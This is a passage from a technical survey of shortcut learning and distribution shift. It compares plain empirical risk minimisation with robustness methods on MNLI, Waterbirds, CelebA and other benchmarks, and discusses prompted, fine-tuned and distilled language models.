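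$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

where *X*<sub>worst</sub> and *Y*<sub>worst</sub> are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. *K* is high if a model trained with equal weight on every group predicts those labels much better than ERM does. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MNLI. Reweighting thus doesn't help at all with MNLI's worst group, which suggests that the negation shortcut is only a small part of what makes those pairs hard. This fits the small gains from balancing MNLI, although Group DRO's gain of about 10 points shows that there is room for improvement.

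MNLI passes the first two tests but fails the third. That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because *K* depends on the network, and the researchers warn against comparing its values for BERT with those for the image network. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the study, so the third test compares MNLI mostly with image benchmarks.

They also suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by computing *K*, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. On eight image datasets, this gave an average worst-group accuracy of 71.8%. Always using Group DRO, which had the best average over all the benchmarks, gave 71.5%. Always using resampling, which had the best average over the benchmarks that passed the tests, gave 72.3%. The differences are small, and simple resampling did at least as well as matching benchmarks.

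### Rankings at different degrees of shift

Most benchmarks also test only one strength of each change. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) varied the strength by adding ten levels of random noise to images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained models with ERM and more than 20 other methods on the mildest conditions, then tested them at every level.

The models that did best under mild noise often did much worse than others under strong noise. In one case, accuracy fell by more than 10% from one noise level to the next. ERM and several other methods were very accurate at low noise levels but failed at high ones. Some methods beat ERM at high levels but did worse elsewhere. The ERM model relied on small local details of the digits, which predict the label well until the noise covers them.

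The ranking of the two film review models also reverses as fewer reviews fit the shortcut. A benchmark with a single test set would show only one of the two rankings.

Testing only the strongest change doesn't solve the problem. Adding very noisy digits to the clean training data also made the models robust to milder noise, but adding strongly rotated digits didn't reliably improve their performance on slightly rotated ones, and sometimes made it worse.

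## Why does plain training so often keep up?

In the large benchmarks, ERM matched most of the methods designed to avoid shortcuts, even though it relies on them. The two explanations with the most experimental support are that networks trained by ERM usually learn the core features along with the shortcut, and that under many natural shifts the shortcut stays useful enough that relying on it reduces accuracy only slightly. Researchers have also pointed to the effects of multiple shortcuts, wrong labels and the learning rate.

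### Good features with bad weights

A network can fail on examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, either because the features from its earlier layers contain too little information about the task or because its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

To find out which, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that led the SubpopBench averages:

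1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels and cut every group to the size of the smallest, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Run these examples through the frozen network and record their features.
5. Fit a new last layer to the features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
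6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The table compares the results with published figures for Group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
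| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining the last layer (DFR) closes three-quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on MNLI and all of it on CivilComments, though average accuracy on CivilComments falls by 4.9 points. DFR has an advantage over Group DRO in this comparison because it trains on the group-labelled validation data, which Group DRO uses only for tuning.

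Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird, so no training example contradicted the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but it often misclassified them when the background didn't match.

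Much of that ability came from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took an image network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new last layer, and reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. They found that pretraining was also crucial for BERT on MNLI.

Networks can also learn core features without pretraining, within limits. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. Training a new last layer still gave high accuracy if the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time,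 the core feature could be recovered for all three kinds of picture.

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), which introduced PDE, seems to contradict this. Its theoretical analysis of a two-layer network concludes that ERM quickly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the core feature. But that small network learns both features from scratch, while BERT already has many useful features before it is trained on MNLI. The car and truck pictures show that a large enough difference in difficulty between the features can hide the core feature in practice too.

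Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether Group DRO learns better features than ERM. They trained networks with both methods, then trained a new last layer for each. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments, no method led ERM by more than one or two points after this step. Retraining improved the best Group DRO networks on only one dataset, which consists of satellite images and uses later years for testing. Group DRO's advantage thus comes almost entirely from how its last layer weights the features.

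This helps explain why methods without group labels struggle to beat ERM. They start with features much like ERM's, and choosing better weights requires some evidence of which features will fail, which the training environments don't always provide. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze an image network and trained only what came after it, so any difference between methods had to come from their objectives. Average accuracy on unseen environments was 62.2% for both ERM and IRM on one dataset, 74.3% and 74.5% on another, and 56.5% and 56.1% on a third. The paper reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own method, so better weights existed than the ones IRM learned.

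Results from last-layer retraining are weaker evidence about natural shifts, because the balanced examples came from the same source as the training data. A developer who moves from product reviews to tweets has no balanced set of tweets, and the useful features may also be different.

### Accuracy on the line

For natural shifts, the main explanation is that a model's accuracy on shifted data tends to rise with its accuracy on data like its training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on both kinds of data. It plotted one accuracy against the other after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The share of variation that the line explained (R²) was 0.997 for a new version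 of a standard test set, 0.991 for the same kinds of object drawn from another image collection, and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years, using accuracy in the worst region.

Changing the network's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but not off it. Earlier studies that Miller and colleagues cite found that many methods meant to improve robustness, including distributionally robust training, did no better than ERM on several of these shifts. If a method gives up ordinary accuracy and stays on the line, it loses accuracy on the shifted data too.

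Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the features follow a normal distribution with mean *yμ* and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy

$$\text{acc}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new data, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

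$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term nearly vanishes and leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, for example, a model that scores 90% on familiar data scores 81.5% on new data. A method that lowers accuracy on familiar data to 87% also lowers accuracy on new data to 78.5%.

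The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights, but a shift that breaks a shortcut is related to them. Suppose a review has two scores, one for its opinion words and one for its genre. In training, both average +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. In the new data, the opinion score has the same distribution, but the genre score averages *m* for positive reviews and −*m* for negative ones. A classifier that uses only the opinion score is right Φ(1) of the time, whatever the value of *m*. One that adds the two scores is right Φ((1 + *m*)/√2) of the time.

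| Genre score in the new data (*m*) | Opinion score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5, half as strong | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0, no relation to the label | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1, reversed | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The classifier that uses the shortcut stays ahead until *m* falls below about 0.41. As in the break-even example with film reviews, a shortcut can lose more than half its strength and still be worth using. Tests with milder shifts would show both accuracies rising together, even though one classifier depends on a feature that could fail completely.

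### Do the benchmarks test shortcuts at all?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this point in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the condition as the shortcut being reversed or sufficiently weakened in the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues then checked the leading datasets and found that most still show the line. They conclude that ERM's good results on these datasets don't show that it copes with shortcuts, because the shortcuts never became harmful.

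Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the audit, which covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. It also gives an example of what such benchmarks can miss. A model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could overlook untreated patients. The researchers also applied their conditions to CivilComments, a text dataset, and found that spurious correlations were a concern there too. That fits the WILDS results, in which CivilComments was the only dataset where all three alternatives beat ERM.

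The reply is convincing about what the benchmarks measure, but their results still matter. Developers do face changes such as a new camera or a later year, and if ERM does well on these, developers have little reason to use anything else. Choosing only benchmarks without the line would also bias the comparison against ERM, as BOSS did by selecting test sets on which plain training failed.

Another method won't necessarily beat ERM even where models' accuracies on familiar and new data don't fall along a line. The clearest exception to the linear pattern that Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Some models therefore generalise much better than others, yet CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all failed to beat ERM on this dataset in WILDS.

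Models with higher ordinary accuracy may do worse on out-of-distribution data more often than Miller and colleagues' results suggest. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In these cases, choosing models by ordinary validation accuracy, as most benchmarks recommend, would pick the wrong ones.

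Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a clean line often comes from pooling unlike test examples, which can hide failures. Their method, OODSelect, searches a test set for subsets on which the line does not hold. Such a search could simply collect the hardest examples, which every model gets wrong, so the researchers separated out the most often misclassified examples, according to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The subsets they found were also coherent in meaning, so they are more likely to reflect a real pattern than chance.

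Almost all of this evidence comes from images. For text, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, compared models that had equal accuracy on familiar data, using 14 datasets for inference, sentiment and question answering. If a single line described all models, those with equal ordinary accuracy would also do equally well elsewhere. The results depended on the task:

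| Change to the model | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | Little change | Better | Little change |
| Pretraining on more text | Better | Better | Little change |
| Fine-tuning with a written prompt | Better with few examples | Better with few examples | Not tested |

The entries describe average accuracy on other datasets, and results for individual pairs of datasets can differ. When Liu, Kumar and colleagues trained on SST's single sentences and tested on full IMDb reviews, larger BERT models did better on SST but no better on IMDb. They attribute this to the length of the reviews, which is not a shortcut. The benefit of written prompts disappeared once models had about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. For text, ordinary accuracy is thus a useful guide to accuracy on new sources, but pretraining can raise accuracy on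 those sources above what ordinary accuracy predicts.

### Several shortcuts at once

Avoiding a shortcut can also fail to pay off because the model turns to another. In the earlier film review example with two shortcut words, the model followed "horror" whenever "horror" and "sequel" disagreed. If a developer removes "horror", the model has to follow "sequel":

| Reviews | Uses both words | "Horror" removed |
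|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 70% |
| "Horror" misleads | 0% | 70% |
| "Sequel" misleads | 90% | 0% |

A test built around "horror" would show a 70-point gain, while one built around "sequel" would show a 90-point loss. A natural shift may weaken both words, and the two effects could then largely cancel out.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem on images in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task in their UrbanCars dataset is to identify the type of car in a picture, and a model can use two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. They found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on the other. Joshi, Xue and colleagues later showed that some of these failures came from poor tuning.

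The evidence on text is similar but weaker. Group DRO trained with negation labels lost some accuracy on MNLI's overlap group, but results are mixed on whether discounting shortcuts in the hypothesis helps or hurts on HANS. Discounting hypothesis shortcuts and word overlap together improved accuracy on tests of both, so this problem affects developers mainly when they don't know all the shortcuts.

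### Wrong labels

IRM's largest gains over ERM came from experiments in which researchers had flipped a fifth or a quarter of the training labels. A large network can fit every training example, but it has to memorise the ones that its features don't explain. Suppose a shortcut fits the true label for a share ρ of *n* examples, the core feature always fits it, and someone then flips a share η of the labels at random. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise η*n* examples. One that uses the shortcut has to memorise more, and the difference is

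$$n(1-\rho)(1-2\eta)$$

For 1,000 film reviews with ρ = 0.9 and correct labels, the core feature leaves no exceptions and "horror" leaves 100. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the core feature leaves 250 and "horror" leaves 300. This halves the core feature's advantage, so a network is more likely to rely on the shortcut if the shortcut is easier to learn. In Colored MNIST and many of the text experiments, the shortcut followed the flipped labels instead of the true ones. If "horror" did the same, it would leave only 100 exceptions compared with the core feature's 250, so ERM would rely on it even if both features were equally easy to learn.

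Qiao and Low (*Understanding Domain Generalization*, 2024) showed that wrong labels strengthen the effect of spurious correlations on ERM when training data are limited, and that several alternative methods resist wrong labels better. This resistance gave higher accuracy on new data in synthetic experiments, but not reliably on real benchmark datasets. They suggest that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice than in constructed examples.

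Wrong labels can also break the usual correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. They proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier. Shortcuts can make this worse, because a model that relies on one may give less weight to the more complex core features and let nuisance features influence its predictions more.

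The noise explanation therefore explains IRM's success in constructed tests better than it explains ERM's success on benchmarks. It predicts that ERM will do well where labels are mostly correct, but on real data, adding noise was not enough to make the alternatives win.

### The learning rate

ERM is an objective, and developers still have to choose how to minimise it, including the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts. They tested networks on artificial data, altered images such as coloured digits, and the more natural Waterbirds and CelebA pictures. In the altered images, 2.5% to 10% of the training examples conflicted with the shortcut.

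They trace the effect to conflicting examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence. The film reviews show how this could work. Suppose a model uses only "horror" and is 90% confident in each prediction. Each review shifts the model's score by an amount equal to the error in the predicted probability. The 900 reviews that fit the shortcut increase reliance on "horror" with a total strength of 900 × 0.1 = 90, and the 100 conflicting ones reduce it with a strength of 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the two cancel. If a large step makes the model 99% confident, the totals become 9 and 99, and the next step reduces the reliance on "horror". Extra confidence thus gives misclassified examples more weight, a little like JTT's error sets, but without a preliminary model.

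Barsbey and colleagues also report strong evidence that large learning rates help on standard image tasks partly because those tasks contain hidden shortcuts. If so, a developer who tunes ERM for ordinary accuracy may reduce its reliance on shortcuts without trying to. Part of a new method's published gain could then come from comparing it with a baseline trained at a small learning rate. The experiments did not include language models, which developers usually fine-tune with small learning rates to preserve what the models learned in pretraining.

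Other settings may change only the last layer. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without a penalty on large parameters had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after last-layer retraining. Large learning rates seem to affect the features too, since Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained with them made more use of core features in their internal representations.

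### Which explanations compete?

The good-features explanation is compatible with accuracy on the line. Izmailov and colleagues compared up to 78 networks per image dataset and found that worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining rose linearly with ordinary accuracy on three of four datasets. Before retraining, the relation was much less regular on Waterbirds and CelebA. A better network learns better core features, which help both in and out of distribution, but how much it relies on the shortcut depends partly on the weights of its last layer. Wrong labels and small learning rates can push those weights further towards the shortcut, so they add to this account.

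Researchers disagree mainly about what accuracy on the line means for practice. Miller and colleagues suggest that improving ordinary accuracy is a dependable way, though not necessarily the only one, to improve accuracy on some natural shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues take the same pattern as a sign that the test contains no harmful shortcut. Both can be right about a given dataset. They disagree about how far results from such datasets apply to a developer's future data, and more training runs on the same benchmarks can't settle that. A developer could label a few hundred examples from the new source and count how often each known shortcut still predicts the right label.

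The same examples could show whether ERM's features or its last-layer weights limit its accuracy on the new source. If a new last layer fitted to some of them nearly matches a network trained fully on the new source, the features were good enough and the last layer's weights were the problem. If a large gap remains, ERM failed to learn something the new data require. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework of this kind that divides a method's error on unseen environments into components. For sentiment, the labels would need checking first, because a new last layer could raise accuracy by learning that "neutral" means something different in tweets than in three-star reviews.

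The remaining explanations need different experiments. Rerunning ERM and IRM with corrected training labels would show how much label noise matters. If it matters, ERM should gain more than IRM on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Testing the model on each known shortcut separately, before and after removing one, would show whether it had switched to another. To test learning rates, one could take networks with the same ordinary accuracy, give each a new last layer, and compare them. If the advantage of large learning rates disappears, they had changed only the last layer's weights.

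## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a network, usually with billions of parameters, that learns by predicting text. It can then do many tasks from a written instruction, or prompt, without training on labelled examples, so prompting has no equivalent of ERM. The comparison with ERM does apply when a developer fine-tunes the LLM, distils it into a smaller model or fits a simple classifier to its internal activations.

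Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that LLMs still use the shortcuts in MNLI. Methods designed to avoid shortcuts gain a few points over ordinary training on natural language inference and very little on sentiment analysis. The evidence is thin because several of these experiments used small language models or image networks.

### Prompted models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI pairs and gave what was left to eight prompted LLMs. They did the same with ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models and so left fewer cues in the hypotheses. For each model they computed the share of its above-chance accuracy that survived:

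$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{deleted}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

where *s* is accuracy and *c* is chance, one third for three labels. Qwen3.8-27B got 88.9% of the intact MNLI pairs right and about 68% without nouns, so it kept 63%. On ANLI it fell from 75.2% to about 45% and kept 29%.

MNLI has been public for years, so an LLM might have memorised it. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other LLMs wrote the hypotheses, either by following MNLI's instructions or by avoiding known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid those cues. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept without nouns.

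| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |
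| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |

All eight LLMs kept more on the MNLI-style pairs. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested, which kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. Memorisation can't explain this pattern, because the pairs were new. However, the hypotheses without cues are also longer, so cues may not be the only reason for the difference. Most pairs also had only one human annotator.

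The LLMs fell back on the cue when the nouns were missing, but with the sentences intact they did almost as well without it. They got 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs right, 1 to 5 points lower than on the MNLI-style pairs. However, the cue-free pairs only remove the shortcut, while HANS makes it point to the wrong label.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from models favouring one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs. Its retained share is 22% based on raw accuracy, but 49% if each answer's average score is subtracted before the highest is picked. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no scores, so their rows are uncorrected. Grok 4.7 is the only model that reasons before answering and the only one that did nearly as well on ANLI as on MNLI without nouns, but it answered only 400 pairs per task.

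Models now do better on the older challenge sets, but the improvement varies. On intact ANLI pairs, the LLMs scored between 51% and 78%, compared with 36% for the model in BOSS that was trained only on MNLI. The eight LLMs don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so 78% is not an upper limit. For sentiment, fine-tuned models had largely solved the counterfactual film reviews by 2023. Fine-tuned LLMs still fail on much of HANS, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't test.

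Accuracy on MNLI itself has become a poor guide to accuracy on the new pairs. Grok 4.7 labelled at least 94% of each kind of new pair correctly but only 71.8% of MNLI, compared with 87.8% for RoBERTa. This is probably because RoBERTa learned from fine-tuning how MNLI's annotators chose between labels, whereas a prompted model isn't fine-tuned on their choices.

### When nobody knows the pretraining data

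A test is out of distribution only in relation to some training data. For a BERT classifier, researchers usually take that to be the labelled dataset, but for an LLM the pretraining text matters too, and most developers don't publish it. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) defines OOD data as data from a distribution the model did not encounter at any stage of training. Two of the paper's models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining text is not public, so outsiders can't check whether Yelp reviews or SNLI meet that definition.

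An LLM's pretraining text may include a test pair with its label, or only the article that supplied the premise. Researchers can check this for the OLMo models because their developers publish the pretraining text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched it for 13-word sequences from the test pairs. They found the premises of 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round and 21% of those in MNLI, but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses. So the corpus contains many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI but little of the benchmark itself. Pretraining on the passage didn't make a model more robust to deleted words. Of 80 comparisons between pairs with found and unfound premises, 7 showed a clear difference, and those differences went in both directions.

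For other models, researchers have to rely on indirect signs, which can mislead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each test item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. On tasks with two sentences, it recovered 43% to 70% of the words. Most of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence, and the model had copied them, which could be mistaken for memorisation. Excluding those words lowered the rate to between 23% and 35%.

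Exact matching has limits too, because it misses paraphrased copies and the searchable text belonged to OLMo 2, the previous version. Writing new test items avoids both problems, but a new item may still closely resemble text that appears many times in the model's training data. This could happen, for example, with a Wikipedia sentence from September 2026 paired with a hypothesis in MNLI's style.

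An LLM may also have learned the answer to a test question during training. On yes/no questions about biomedical research, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages containing the evidence. For LLMs, a claim about one named shortcut, tested on new examples where the shortcut fails, is therefore easier to defend than a general claim about out-of-distribution accuracy.

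### Fine-tuned models

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two LLMs on a small part of MNLI and tested them on HANS. ERM is plain fine-tuning here. Their alternative, contrastive prior steering (CPS), needs two written statements, one describing the right way to do the task and one describing a tempting wrong way. For the film reviews, these might be "judge the opinions expressed" and "horror films get bad reviews". CPS minimises

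$$\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_-)$$

where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary loss, and *L*<sub>+</sub> and *L*<sub>−</sub> are the losses when the good or the bad statement precedes the example. The minus sign penalises the model for reaching the right label by way of the bad rule. At test time, the developer leaves both statements out.

| Model | Training | MNLI, two labels | HANS | HANS, non-entailments |
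|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 92.0% | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| | Good statement in the prompt | 91.7% | 70.6% | 42.3% |
| | CPS | 91.5% | 73.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain | 92.8% | 72.2% | 45.1% |
| | Good statement in the prompt | 92.8% | 71.5% | 43.4% |
| | CPS | 92.9% | 74.7% | 50.3% |

After plain fine-tuning, both LLMs do much better on HANS than BERT, which scored 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments. They do slightly worse than RoBERTa, a far smaller network, though RoBERTa was trained on much more MNLI data. Both LLMs still label more than half of the misleading pairs as entailments. CPS raises their HANS scores by 3.5 and 2.5 points. Product of experts raised BERT's score by more, 4 to 8 points in the 2019 and 2020 studies and about 11 in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, though BERT had more room to improve. CPS also requires someone to know the shortcut.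 For Llama, the gain on HANS outweighs the loss on MNLI if at least about one in eight test pairs resembles HANS.

The gain was larger on a task where the shortcut reversed. The model had to choose a diagnosis from a case description that sometimes included an early suggestion. These suggestions were right in 70% of the training cases that had one, but misleading in the test. Accuracy rose from 37.0% with plain fine-tuning to 45.2% with CPS. Simply adding the good statement to the training prompts instead gave 43.7%, which is most of the gain, although this barely helped on HANS.

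A developer with a capable pretrained model can also choose not to fine-tune it. In *SAFT*, Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024) tested this option with CLIP, the model pretrained on images and captions. Ordinary fine-tuning on 16 pictures per class raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, from 66.7% to 71.6%, but lowered its average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet from 57.2% to 56.2%. Updating only the 0.1% of parameters with the largest gradients raised accuracy to 72.7% on ImageNet and 61.3% on the altered versions. Keeping the model close to its pretrained state had also helped against planted words in sentiment data. In a smaller test on five language tasks, Nguyen and colleagues' method beat LoRA, a common way to fine-tune LLMs with less computation, on OOD data in four.

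### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher" as well as the correct labels. The standard version gives every example equal weight, which makes it the counterpart of ERM. The method of Kannangara and Dutta, invariance-weighted distillation, gives less weight to examples on which the teacher seems to rely on superficial features:

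1. An LLM rewrites each training example several times, changing features such as style, sentence structure and word overlap but not the label.
2. The teacher classifies every version, and *D<sub>i</sub>* measures how much its predictions for example *i* disagree on average.
3. Each example gets the weight exp(−*D<sub>i</sub>*/τ), where τ sets how strongly disagreement counts.
4. The student trains on all the versions, and the weight applies to the part of the loss that compares it with the teacher.

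With τ = 1, a disagreement of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90 and a disagreement of 0.5 gives 0.61. The table compares the full method with standard distillation and with a version that weights the rewritten examples equally. The students learned from MNLI for the first two tests and from SST for the others.

| Student | Test | Standard | Rewritten examples, equal weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
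| DeBERTa (very small) | HANS | 52.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| | SNLI | 78.3% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| | Yelp reviews | 91.4% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| | Product reviews | 87.3% | 85.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | HANS | 51.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| | SNLI | 78.3% | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| | Yelp reviews | 84.7% | 77.8% | 83.6% |
| | Product reviews | 74.6% | 73.0% | 77.8% |

The full method gains an average of 4.3 points on inference and 0.6 on sentiment. The sentiment gain is doubtful because it comes almost entirely from Qwen on product reviews, where the standard method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs. Qwen also lost 3.4 points on SST itself.

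Nearly all of DeBERTa's 9-point gain on HANS comes from the rewritten examples. Some of these deliberately change word overlap or break the grammatical patterns that HANS tests, so the method relies on knowing the shortcut, much as editing the training data does.

The weights seem to matter little, at least for DeBERTa. In a test with 5,000 training examples, it scored 53.9% on HANS with τ = 30, which makes all the weights almost equal, and 53.4% with τ = 1. On four sentiment sets (the two in the table, tweets and financial news), the two settings differed by at most 0.3 points. Kannangara and Dutta report no results for standard distillation, the counterpart of ERM, on the tweets and financial news, so the gain over it there is unknown. Adding data helped far more than changing the weights, with the DeBERTa student's HANS score rising from 52.0% with 5,000 examples to 68.2% with 50,000.

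### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, fitted to a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Last-layer retraining fits a linear probe on balanced data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* tests a method that needs neither group labels nor knowledge of the shortcut.

Probes usually include a penalty on large weights. The researchers show that this penalty equals

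$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where λ<sub>*j*</sub> is the variance of the activations along direction *j*, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is how far the probe's output moves when the activations shift by one standard deviation in that direction. If a shortcut has a variance of 25 and a core feature a variance of 1, relying on the shortcut costs 1/25 as much. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and none are correlated, which removes the discount.

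ERM here is the same probe without whitening. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. On MNLI it made no significant difference with either BERT or DeBERTa. The whitened MNLI probe relied more on low-variance directions, but those directions were no better for the worst group. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and that the task may need negation. Whitening also gave no significant gain on MNLI when they added it to last-layer retraining.

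None of these networks is an LLM, and the researchers had fine-tuned each one on its dataset. A probe on an LLM that never trained on the task would use different activations, so the result could be better or worse.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a strong pretrained model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines when the strong model learns to rely on the same spurious correlation as the weaker one.

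Let ℓ be the rare group's share of the teacher's training data, *u* its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student, and *t* its share of the test data. In their regression model, if there is plenty of unlabelled data and the two networks represent the groups in unrelated ways, the errors due to the shortcut are proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } (t-\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } (u-\ell)^2$$

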